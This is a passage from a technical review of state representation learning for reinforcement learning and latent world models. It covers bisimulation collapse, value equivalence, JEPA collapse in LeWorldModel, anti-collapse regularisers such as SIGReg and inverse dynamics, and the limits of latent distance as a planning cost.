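Suppose instead that the robot has never reached cell 4, so every reward so far has been 0. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states it has visited. $W_1$ is an average of such distances, so it can't exceed $D$. The reward term is zero, and the recursion gives

$$D\le 0+\gamma D$$

Since γ is below 1, $D$ must be 0, so all the visited cells count as equivalent, even one that is a single step from the goal. More generally, $D$ is at most the largest reward difference divided by $1-\gamma$, so nearly constant rewards place all the states close together.

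The older, policy-independent distance takes the largest difference over all actions and uses the true rewards, so a poor policy can't shrink it to zero. It would keep cell 3 separate because stepping right from there reaches the goal. But the robot can't calculate this distance until it has learned about the reward.

The problem becomes serious when a neural network learns the distance. The algorithm Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match $d_\pi$, while the policy acts on those latent states. If all the distances are zero, the encoder learns to give every cell the same latent state. The policy then can't act differently in different cells, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate them. This collapse happens because the encoder correctly matches a target that has gone to zero, whereas collapse under latent prediction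 losses happens because a constant is easy to predict.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested DBC on control tasks with rare rewards. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled, while a standard algorithm without bisimulation solved the task. Their measurements on this task show embedding explosion, in which latent distances grow without limit, rather than collapse. In another task, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and every method without an added reward for exploring stayed near zero, including the one without bisimulation. The mathematics of collapse is sound, but these experiments don't show that collapse caused the failures.

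The paper limits the size of latent states to prevent explosion and proposes two remedies for collapse. One is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching states that its model predicted badly. This creates reward differences even when the environment provides none. But it can't fix an encoder that has already collapsed completely, because a constant latent state is perfectly predictable, so the intrinsic reward is also zero.

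The other remedy trains the network to infer the agent's action from the latent states before and after it. If all the cells look alike, a step left and a step right look alike too, so this task directly penalises collapse. It also doesn't reward the encoder for representing a randomly flickering lamp, since the robot's actions don't affect the lamp. Combining these remedies with the size limit gave the best results on the hill task. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

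These fixes have not fully solved the problem. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DBC as prone to both collapse and explosion. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual distance defines the reward gap too imprecisely to represent some situations. They also argue that the relative importance of reward differences and next-state differences changes during training, so they replace the usual fixed weights with adaptive ones.

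*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the zero-reward case. The system learns to predict a range of possible rewards for each state and action, and uses the difference between random draws from these ranges in place of the observed reward difference. Because the ranges always have some width, the average difference is above zero even where every true reward is 0. The full system also has an exploration bonus. In simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards, it succeeded 98.4% of the time at pushing an object back and 87.9% of the time at pulling one with a stick. Without the bonus, using predicted rewards still worked better than using true rewards on most of the three tasks compared.

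The accompanying theorem guarantees less than these results might suggest. It shows that random noise keeps states apart on average, but noise would separate lamp-on from lamp-off as readily as cell 1 from cell 3. Liang and colleagues also train the predictor on rewards summed over several future steps, which may explain more of the improvement than the noise does, because a single success then also counts toward the states that led to it.

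### Models that only have to get values right

Bisimulation compares states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole models, and ask only that they agree on the calculations that the agent will use them for. The basic calculation is the Bellman update,

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big]$$

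A Bellman update estimates the value of state $s$ as the expected reward for the policy's action $A$ plus the discounted value $v$ of the next state $S'$. Given a set of policies and value functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set. A model can therefore get many transitions wrong and still be as useful to the agent as an accurate model.

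Fewer models qualify as the set grows. A transition model for the corridor, which has four cells and three actions, has 36 free numbers. Once the policies cover all three actions, Grimm and colleagues' bound leaves at most 24 of them free if the model has to agree on two independent value functions, and at most 12 if it has to agree on three. If it has to agree on four, only the true transitions qualify.

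They tested this by giving models too little capacity to fully represent small environments, including a grid of four rooms and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible, especially when capacity was most limited. Some of these tests used the true values of random policies, which a learner wouldn't normally have, but the advantage also appeared with functions the agent could represent. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

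Value equivalence doesn't by itself prevent blindness, because it tests a model only against a chosen set of value functions. If the set contains only a constant function, the next state doesn't affect the update, and any transition model passes. An agent with a collapsed encoder can represent only constant value functions, so almost any model would pass a test that uses the agent's own functions. The rewards still have to match, however, and a one-state model can't reproduce a reward that is 1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 3.

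### How far merging can go

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that even bisimulation is stricter than good decisions require. States with different immediate rewards and next states can share an internal state if each action has the same optimal value in all of them. An action's optimal value is the discounted reward from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards.

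In one example, with γ set to 0.9, one state gives no reward but always leads to a better group of states. Another gives a reward of about 0.24 but leads to that group only half the time. Both states have a value of about 4.74, so merging them loses nothing that matters for the decision, even though they fail the bisimulation test.

It isn't enough for the states to share the same best action. Hutter gives a case with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β, in which only the immediate reward counts:

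| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better in both states. If the agent merges the states, it can judge each action only by its average reward. Always taking α keeps the agent in state 0, for an average of 1/6. Always taking β splits its time evenly between the states, for an average of 1/4, so β looks better in the merged model. Merging fails here because the two states have very different values and the actions affect how much time the agent spends in each.

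Merging by optimal action values can shrink any environment to a limited number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent may lose at most $\varepsilon$ in value, the number of internal states need not exceed

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 1, a tenth of the highest possible value, this gives 9 million states however complicated the environment is. But building such a map requires the optimal action values, and an agent that already had those wouldn't need the map. The result is useful only if the agent can find a suitable map by learning.

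An agent can't judge a map by checking whether the resulting model is consistent with itself, because, as Hutter points out, even a one-state model satisfies its own Bellman equations exactly. He proposes comparing the map with a finer one instead. Merging states is acceptable if the finer model gives them all the same action values and the same best action. Merging cells 3 and 4 fails this test, but a robot can detect the failure only if it still has a model that keeps them separate.

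## How learned representations collapse

Hutter's one-state model is perfectly self-consistent but useless. Neural networks can develop the same problem when they learn by predicting their own internal states, as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) do. A JEPA encodes two related inputs, such as two crops of one image or two consecutive video frames, and trains a predictor to infer one latent state from the other, without having to reproduce the pixels. LeWorldModel, the small system described in the opening section, is a JEPA.

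### Why a constant encoder has zero loss

With $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the predictor, LeWorldModel's prediction loss, averaged over recorded transitions, is

$$L=\mathbb E\big[\|g(f(o_t),a_t)-f(o_{t+1})\|^2\big]$$

The encoder appears in both the prediction and the target. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that the loss is exactly zero if the encoder gives every frame the same latent state $z^\star$ and the predictor always outputs $z^\star$. A squared distance can't be negative, so no other encoder does better.

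If the target were the next frame itself, a constant encoder would do badly, because a single latent state can't yield different images. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison with value learning. A value learner also uses its own estimates as targets, but each target includes a reward from the environment that the learner can't change, while the JEPA loss includes no such fixed quantity.

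Training may not find a zero-loss solution even when one exists, so it helps to follow the gradient in a small case. Suppose the corridor robot steps left or right at random, as in the code-length example. Let $x$ be its position measured from the middle of the corridor, so the four cells are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The encoder outputs $wx$, where $w$ is its only adjustable parameter. The predictor multiplies this output by $p$ and doesn't receive the direction of the step, so it can't be exact.

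The best value of $p$ is 0.7, whatever $w$ is, and the loss is then about $0.64w^2$. Once $p$ reaches that value, training can lower the loss further only by shrinking $w$. With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks $w$ by about 13%. After ten updates, $w$ has fallen from 1 to 0.26 and the loss from 0.64 to 0.04. Every error has shrunk because the latent states of the four cells have moved closer together, but the predictor is no better at predicting where the robot will go.

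Camera images contain many unpredictable things, such as a flickering lamp, and the encoder can always reduce the resulting prediction error by shrinking the latent states or dropping the unpredictable part. If the robot's steps were perfectly predictable, this pressure would disappear, because an informative encoder could also reach zero loss.

Collapse comes from the training objective and doesn't require an agent with goals. Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel on recordings without rewards or goals, and a planner uses the model only after training. Collapse can also happen in a network that never controls a robot.

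### Partial collapse

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all inputs get nearly the same latent state, from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states vary along only a few of the available directions. For example, a latent state of 192 numbers might contain only ten independent quantities.

Training often stops short of complete collapse even without any protection against it. Ivashkov and colleagues trained encoders on the prediction loss alone, then used probes, small models that estimate physical quantities from the latent state. They scored each probe by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than the average. In Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a linear probe scored 0.29 for the agent's position and 0.20 for the block's orientation. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the score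 was 0.90 for the gripper's position but only 0.27 for how far open it was, which matters for picking up the cube.

In Two-Room, a simple navigation task, the linear probe scored 0.83 for the agent's position and a more flexible probe scored 0.99. This suggests the representation kept nearly all the information about position, but in a distorted form.

Losing dimensions can be harmless. Ivashkov and colleagues also trained an encoder, this time with protection against collapse, on images of a dot moving around a white square. Each latent state had 64 numbers, but nearly all the variation lay along two directions. Two coordinates fully describe the dot's position, so the other 62 dimensions weren't needed.

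### Keeping the background and losing the robot

An encoder can also produce varied latent states that leave out what matters. Chen, Hou and colleagues call one form of this problem "static collapse" in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models* (2026). They made a second version of Cube with a different photograph in the background of each episode. Each photograph stayed fixed throughout its episode and replaced only pixels at least a metre away, so the robot, the cube and the physics were the same in both versions. They trained LeWorldModel on each version with identical settings.

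On the original version, a probe could locate the robot from the latent state to within 2.7 cm and the cube to within 1.3 cm. With photographs, the errors rose to 13.0 cm and 10.5 cm, and planning success fell from 74% to 52%. Latent states from the same episode clustered tightly, even though the arm and cube had moved.

Encoding the background photograph satisfies both parts of the training loss. The photograph doesn't change during an episode, so predicting it is trivial, but it does change between episodes, which gives the latent states the variety that LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term requires. The encoder is therefore under little pressure to represent the arm.

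LeWorldModel did even worse on LIBERO-Object, a set of robot tasks in scenes with several objects, where it succeeded 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues again blame static collapse, because most of the objects stay still. This evidence is weaker than that from the photograph experiment, since Chen and colleagues had no matching version without the clutter.

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure, in which actions with different physical effects lead to nearly the same predicted change in the latent state. They ran the same 12 action sequences in the simulator from each of 100 states in Two-Room, then checked whether sequences that led to very different places also had very different predicted latent changes. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.35, where 1 would mean both sets had exactly the same order. Their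 own method raised it to 0.53.

One explanation for representation collapse is that some features help with prediction more than others. A lasting visual feature directly reduces uncertainty about the future latent state. The effect of an action helps only if the model combines the action with the current state correctly, so the training signal for it is weaker.

Qiao and colleagues call this "causal dynamics information collapse", a strong term given that the correlation was still well above zero. LeWorldModel also succeeded in 88% of Two-Room episodes and 96% of Push-T episodes under normal conditions. But random noise in the camera image cut its Push-T success to 15%, while the method from *AVL-JEPA* still reached 82%.

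### Rebuilding or comparing images

One of the oldest remedies for collapse is to add a decoder, a network that reconstructs the original image from the latent state. The decoder could reconstruct only one image from a constant latent state, so complete collapse would raise the loss. Balestriero and LeCun note that reconstruction makes the latent state as informative about the input as possible.

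A representation trained by reconstruction includes information that the agent doesn't need. Reconstruction error also tends to weight all pixels equally, so small objects have little influence on it. A 4-by-4-pixel object fills only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image, and an encoder could drop it with almost no increase in error.

Saanum and Schulz (2022), in *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had another objection to decoders. They wanted latent states that changed in simple ways when the agent moved, and saw that an encoder could achieve this by giving every state the same latent state. A decoder would prevent that, but it could also arrange the latent states by how places look instead of by how the agent moves between them.

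They used a contrastive loss instead, which penalises the encoder when it gives different observations similar latent states. This also rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't determine which differences the encoder uses to keep the observations apart. If the images in a comparison come from different episodes of the photograph version of Cube, the encoder can tell them apart by the background alone.

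Chen and colleagues therefore compare frames from the same episode. Their loss measures whether the predicted change in the latent state matches the true next frame better than it matches six other frames from that episode. All seven have the same background, so the encoder has to represent something that moves. Some of the six may show almost the same movement as the true next frame, so the loss grades them by optical flow, an estimate of how far and in what direction each part of the image has moved.

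Adding this loss to LeWorldModel raised success from 52% to 78% on the photograph version and from 14% to 54% on LIBERO-Object. The probe's error for the robot's position fell from 13.0 cm to 3.6 cm. Without the grading, success was 56% and 34%. The method assumes that the background stays still, and Chen and colleagues warn that a moving background could distort the optical-flow comparison.

### Why stop-gradient works

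A stop-gradient leaves the value of the loss unchanged but changes the gradient used in training. Each update treats the target $f(o_{t+1})$ as a constant, so it can move the prediction toward the target, but the target can move toward the prediction only as a side effect.

Many systems also take the target from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule for updating the copy's parameters $\bar\phi$ from the encoder's current parameters $\phi$:

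$$\bar\phi_t=\rho\,\phi_t+(1-\rho)\,\bar\phi_{t-1}$$

When $\rho$ is small, the copy lags well behind the encoder. BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), an image-learning method from 2020, uses such a slow copy. Soon after, SimSiam showed that a stop-gradient can work without a slow copy, that is, with $\rho=1$.

Neither change removes the constant solution, which still has zero loss. Tang and colleagues explain why training doesn't go there. In the corridor example, a stop-gradient changes the gradient for $w$ to

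$$2wp\,(1.25p-0.875)$$

Here 1.25 is the average of $x^2$, and 0.875 is the average product of the robot's position and its next position. At the best predictor, $p=0.7$, the bracket is zero, so $w$ does not change. Collapse at $w=0$ would still minimise the loss, but the updates no longer move $w$ towards it.

The formula also shows why the predictor has to be good. If $p$ is 0.9, the gradient is positive and $w$ shrinks, but if $p$ is 0.5, $w$ grows. Tang and colleagues note that the BYOL and SimSiam papers both found that near-optimal predictors were important in practice.

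Their general proof covers a table Φ with one row for each state and $k$ columns, so that each row is a latent state of $k$ numbers. A matrix $P$ predicts the next latent state, and training always keeps $P$ at its best value for the current Φ. As in ordinary linear regression, the errors left by the best $P$ are then uncorrelated with every column of Φ. Under a stop-gradient, these leftover errors alone determine how Φ changes. Every change is therefore at right angles to all the existing columns:

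$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)=0$$

The dot means the rate of change during training. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ contains the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, and it never changes. The columns can rotate together, but they can't shrink to zero, and columns that start out pointing in different directions can't line up with one another.

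The proof assumes infinitely small updates, a linear predictor and a separate table entry for each state. Tang and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter in 100 small random environments, using two columns that started at right angles. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular under the full method, but began to line up when the gradient could flow through the target or when noise corrupted the predictor. With updates of realistic size, the representation partially collapsed even under the full method.

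*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) likewise proves that stop-gradients prevent collapse in linear models, with or without a slow copy. No comparable guarantee exists for deep networks, and Maes and colleagues argue that this kind of training doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

A stop-gradient also doesn't control which information survives. Tang and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, training tends to favour patterns that strongly link one step to the next. A photograph that stays fixed for a whole episode links steps as strongly as any pattern can, so the theory gives no reason to expect a stop-gradient to protect against static collapse.

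### Controlling the spread of latent states

Another group of methods directly penalises latent states that are too alike across a batch. VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, has two such penalties. Its variance term acts against complete collapse by penalising any number in the latent state that varies too little across the batch. Its covariance term acts against dimensional collapse by penalising numbers that rise and fall together, since an encoder could otherwise satisfy the variance term by copying one number many times.

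Variance and correlation don't fully describe the latent states. An encoder with a single latent number could assign −1 to half the images and +1 to the other half. The variance would be 1, which doesn't indicate collapse, and there would be no second number to correlate with the first, but the encoder would distinguish only two kinds of image.

Methods of this type can also be hard to tune. PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, has seven loss terms and six weights to set. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs.

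Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA replaces these terms with a single penalty, SIGReg, which grows as the distribution of latent states departs from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto many random directions and compares each one-dimensional result with a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the whole distribution is Gaussian if every possible projection is. A constant encoder gets a high penalty because each of its projections is a single spike rather than a bell curve.

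LeWorldModel applies this penalty to a model with actions:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ is the batch of latent states. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 random directions and set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. They use no stop-gradient and no slow copy, and $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs careful tuning.

The penalty is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches that got a low penalty despite occupying only some of the dimensions. With batches of 256 latent states of 64 dimensions each, SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. With 256 dimensions per latent state, it accepted a batch in which three quarters of the dimensions had collapsed.

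More random directions don't solve this, but larger batches help. If a Gaussian batch occupies only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, its spread differs from one random direction to another, and the variance of these differences is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

When latent states are confined to 48 of 64 dimensions, their measured spread varies across directions with a variance of about 0.010. But the measured spread of a proper Gaussian batch also varies by chance, with a variance of about 2 divided by the batch size. That is 0.008 for 256 latent states, which is too close to 0.010 to distinguish the two reliably, and 0.002 for 1,024. In tests with batches of 1,024, SIGReg rejected those confined to 48 dimensions.

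Ordinary training might never produce such carefully chosen batches, but Das and Chaudhari also found that LeJEPA's latent states had far fewer effective dimensions than the Gaussian target throughout training. The practical harm was modest in one of their comparisons, where a stricter penalty raised image classification accuracy from 78.9% to 81.0%.

The Gaussian target can also require representations to vary along too many dimensions. LeWorldModel did worse than older methods in Two-Room, the simplest of its tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that representations of an environment with so few independent quantities are hard to spread evenly over a high-dimensional latent space.

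The experiments with photographs show a more basic limit. Qiao and colleagues observe that the VICReg and SIGReg penalties depend on the latent states but not on the actions that led from one to the next. If the images are varied enough, an encoder can satisfy either penalty without encoding anything about how the scene changes.

### Recovering the action

An inverse-dynamics loss addresses this. It is the action-guessing task that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong used against bisimulation collapse, with another network, $h$, making the guess:

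$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb E\big[\|h(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\|^2\big]$$

Ivashkov and colleagues use this loss as their world model's only protection against collapse. If the encoder is constant, $h$ gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than guess the average action. Suppose the corridor robot steps left (−1) and right (+1) equally often. The average is 0, and the squared error is always 1. The average error can fall below 1 only if the latent states contain some information about the robot's movement.

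When Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder ignored it, as the flickering lamp example would suggest. In planning tests on Cube, their model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the same architecture with SIGReg. The advantage may be smaller, since Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 84% and 74%.

An encoder can reach zero on both the prediction loss and the inverse-dynamics loss without learning a good state map. Suppose the corridor is a ring of 12 cells, and the encoder records only the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3. A step to the right always moves the remainder one place forward in the cycle 0, 1, 2, and a step to the left moves it one place back. The next latent state is perfectly predictable and the action is always recoverable, so both losses can be zero. But cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a latent state, so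 a robot in cell 1 would seem to have already reached a goal in cell 4. The encoders in *Sensorimotor World Models* didn't fail this way, and in simple environments their latent states closely matched the true layout, although the loss didn't require it.

The encoder may also discard information that the agent can't influence. In the parcel game, no action changes the label that shows the right door, so the encoder doesn't need the label to identify actions. Hutter's original criterion discarded the same label for a different reason. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may drop information needed for later tasks, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug". They also list other limitations, including that two actions may have the same visible effect and that an encoder that gets one frame at a time can't represent velocity.

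Qiao and colleagues combine inverse dynamics with SIGReg. After training the network that infers actions, they freeze it and continue training the encoder on noisy images, with clean future frames as the targets. The encoder could learn to represent noisy and clean images alike by discarding information, but the action loss penalises it for discarding the effects of actions. The method helped most when the camera image was disturbed. On undisturbed images, success rose from 88% to 93% in Two-Room and from 73% to 78% in Cube, with no gain in Push-T or Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm.

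Chen and colleagues tested several of these protections with the same planner. The figures are success rates in percent:

| System | Protection against collapse | Cube | Cube with photographs | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 74 | 52 | 14 |
| PLDM | VICReg-style terms and inverse dynamics | 65 | 62 | 38 |
| Sensorimotor world model | Inverse dynamics | 84 | 78 | 40 |
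| Chen and colleagues' model | SIGReg and same-episode comparisons | 76 | 78 | 54 |
| DINO-WM | Frozen, pretrained encoder | 78 | 68 | 68 |

The same-episode comparisons don't make SIGReg redundant. Without it, success fell from 78% to 58% with photographs and from 54% to 14% on LIBERO-Object.

DINO-WM, which did best on LIBERO-Object, avoids collapse by using a frozen encoder that was already trained on a large collection of images. Because world-model training never changes the encoder, it also can't make the encoder represent anything that the earlier training left out. DINO-WM takes about 11 seconds to plan a trajectory that LeWorldModel plans in about a tenth of a second.

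## Planning toward goals measured in the agent's own representation

The systems in that comparison all plan as LeWorldModel does, by searching for actions that minimise the latent distance to a goal image, $\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2$. If the encoder maps every image to the same latent state, and the predictor always outputs that state, this distance is zero before the robot moves, and no action can change it.

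### How the planner searches

A robot's action sequence is a list of continuous numbers, so a planner can't try every possibility. The cross-entropy method searches by repeated sampling. Maes and colleagues use it with LeWorldModel as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor, starting from the latent state of the current camera image, and calculate its cost.
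3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest costs, called the elites.
4. Centre the bell curve on the elites' average, give it their spread, and draw 300 new sequences from it.

The planner repeats this for 30 rounds in Push-T and 10 in the other tasks, then uses the final average as its plan. The robot carries out all 25 actions in the plan, takes a new image and plans again. In the usual test, the goal image comes from 25 steps later in a recording, and the robot has 50 actions to reproduce it, enough for two plans. The encoder and predictor stay fixed throughout. Maes and colleagues note that the search may not find the best plan.

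The planner chooses elites by ranking the sequences by cost, so it would choose the same plans if every latent distance were a thousand times smaller. Under complete collapse, all the sequences tie. The 30 elites are then arbitrary, and their average drifts at random, to about half a standard deviation from zero after ten rounds. The robot carries out arbitrary actions while its goal cost stays at zero. If the cost also included a small penalty for movement, the best plan would be to stand still, as it was for the corridor robot that merged all four cells.

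### Planning with a collapsed encoder

Min and colleagues tested this in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* by training LeWorldModel without SIGReg, its Gaussian penalty. Prediction error five model steps ahead fell more than 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but planning success fell on every task. The last column of the table comes from a separate, larger test of healthy models in the same paper.

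| Task | Collapsed (%) | Healthy (%) | Healthy, 256 episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 92 | 89 |
| Two-Room | 40 | 88 | 86 |
| Reacher | 18 | 55.6 | 59 |
| Cube | 48 | 74 | 64 |

Shrinking the latent states lowers the squared error without making the predictions any better, so the fall in prediction error may overstate how much the predictions improved. For the same reason, raw prediction errors from two different encoders aren't comparable.

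The success rates are also rough. Most come from a single set of 50 episodes, though the healthy Reacher figure averages five sets. Min and colleagues offer the comparison only as an illustration. With 50 episodes, a success rate near 48% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) found similar variation in its Cube tests, with standard deviations of 5.9 to 9.3 points across sets of 50 episodes. With the larger test as the baseline, the drop on Cube is 16 points instead of 26.

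Some of these goals are easy to reach by accident, which may help explain why a collapsed model succeeds 40% or 48% of the time. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, random actions succeeded in 25% of Two-Room episodes when the goal was 25 steps ahead and in 0% when it was 100 steps ahead.

Cube has a different loophole. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes an episode as successful if the cube ends near its goal position, wherever the arm is. A robot that never touches the cube therefore succeeds if the cube barely moved between the start and goal images. *LeWAM* (2026) illustrates one of its own "degenerate" Cube successes and corrects its short-distance test by taking the end of the arm into account. It also measures the success of random actions and of no action, to show how much of a score depends on having a model.

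Some of the remaining success may also come from incomplete collapse. In latent-lab's *Two Rooms JEPA world models (ONNX)*, a small browser demonstration, a deliberately collapsed model reached 44% success, compared with 97% for one that had not collapsed. The collapsed model's latent states had a standard deviation of 0.001, against 1.16 for the other model, but the planner could still have used any information left in those differences. Neither experiment separates this explanation from luck. Push-T is the clearest case, since the block has to match the goal in both position and angle, and the collapsed model succeeded in about one episode out of 50.

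### When a healthy model ranks plans badly

Min and colleagues' main experiments use healthy models. For each task, they took 64 starting situations and, for each situation, 300 action sequences from the last round of LeWorldModel's search. They ran every sequence in the simulator to measure how close it actually came to the goal.

This let them test the latent cost by ranking the sequences in two ways. One ranking used the latent distance from the predicted outcome to the goal, as a planner does. The other used the latent distance from an encoded image of the real outcome to the goal, which removes prediction error. The table gives the rank correlation of each with the true distance to the goal, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The other four model families are PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA, which also uses frozen pretrained image features.

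| Task | LeWorldModel, predicted outcome | LeWorldModel, real outcome | Other four families, real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.56 |
| Two-Room | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 |

In Reacher, LeWorldModel's latent distance ranks real outcomes almost perfectly, so the problem is predicting them. On Cube, the latent distance is uninformative about how far the cube is from its goal in all five families, even with perfect knowledge of the outcome, so a better predictor wouldn't help. The correlations stayed near zero even in cases where all 300 sequences left the cube at different distances from its goal, so ties don't explain the result.

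These correlations probably make the planners look worse than they are. By the last round, the search has already discarded the worst plans, and ranking 300 similar plans is harder than telling a good plan from a bad one. That would explain how LeWorldModel can solve 64% of Cube episodes with a cost that ranks the final candidates no better than chance.

The experiments also show why lower prediction error needn't produce better plans. Part of the error is common to all the candidate plans from a given start, such as predicting every outcome a little too far to the left. The rest differs from plan to plan. The common part affects the ranking of plans only if it shifts predictions along a direction in which the plans differ. In the four families other than LeWorldModel, the common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the part that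 differs produced a better ranking than correcting only the common part. In a separate test that carried out the plans, however, correcting the common part helped LeWorldModel more in Push-T and Reacher.

The same gap between prediction and planning appears during training. Over ten passes through the Push-T data, LeWorldModel's prediction error, relative to the differences between outcomes, fell by 82%, while its rank correlation rose only from 0.06 to 0.19. On Cube, the error fell by 28% with no clear change in rank correlation.

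### Latent distance over longer ranges

Latent distance is most useful near the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) encoded recorded positions in a navigation arena and compared latent distances with true ones. The correlation was 0.67 for positions less than 20 units apart, but stayed below 0.13 beyond 40 units. Average latent distance rose from 15.9 for the nearest pairs to 20.7 for pairs 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for pairs more than 150 units apart. A planner that starts far from the goal can therefore reduce the latent distance it is minimizing by moving further away.

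*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) measured distance in steps along a route instead. Moving to a neighbouring position with a lower latent distance was usually progress at three steps from the goal, but no better than chance at 12. In Two-Room, with the goal in the right-hand room, every encoder tested placed much of the left-hand room close to the goal in latent space. The images of the two places look similar, but the only way through the wall between them is a door at the bottom.

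A planner in the left-hand room has to accept a temporarily higher cost to reach the door. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that if the plan ends before the cost falls again, the necessary first moves look worse than moves that achieve nothing. The planner's own measure then favors staying against the wall.

One solution is to plan toward intermediate images that a single plan can reach, which improved success in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). Another is to replace latent distance with a learned estimate of progress. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) did this in Two-Room with the same world models and search method. LeWorldModel's success rose from 84% to 100% for goals 25 steps away and from 13% to 73% for goals 100 steps away. PLDM's success on the distant goals went from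 52% to 49%, so the distance measure isn't always what limits the planner.

### Giving latent distances a meaning

An encoder can keep everything the goal requires and still produce a useless distance. Hu and colleagues prove this with an example that works even with two latent numbers. Suppose one number describes the background and has a standard deviation of 1. The other is the robot's position, scaled down so that its standard deviation is $\alpha=0.1$. A probe can recover the position exactly by multiplying the second number by ten. But the background contributes 100 times as much to squared latent distance, and the correlation between squared latent distance and squared true distance is only

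$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/\alpha^4}}\approx 0.01$$

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training loss. At each training step, it samples 4,096 pairs of images and compares their latent distances with the distances between the true states, which the simulator supplies. The added term is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. After training, the planner still uses images alone.

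The table shows the rank correlation between latent and true distances on new images. It also shows planning success with a refined version of the cross-entropy method, averaged over five search budgets. In PointMaze, the agent moves a ball through a maze.

| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, SCALE | Success, LeWorldModel (%) | Success, SCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 68.3 |
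| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 83.4 |

The distances improved much more than the planning did. With the ordinary cross-entropy method, planning gains ranged from 0.3 points in Reacher to 11.7 in Two-Room.

A control experiment used the same information about the true state to train the encoder so that another network could read the state from its output, without any requirement on distances. This left the distance correlations almost unchanged, and SCALE planned better than the control on every task except Push-T, where the control reached 69.1%. Making the state easier to read can therefore help by itself, but it doesn't reliably give the planner a better objective.

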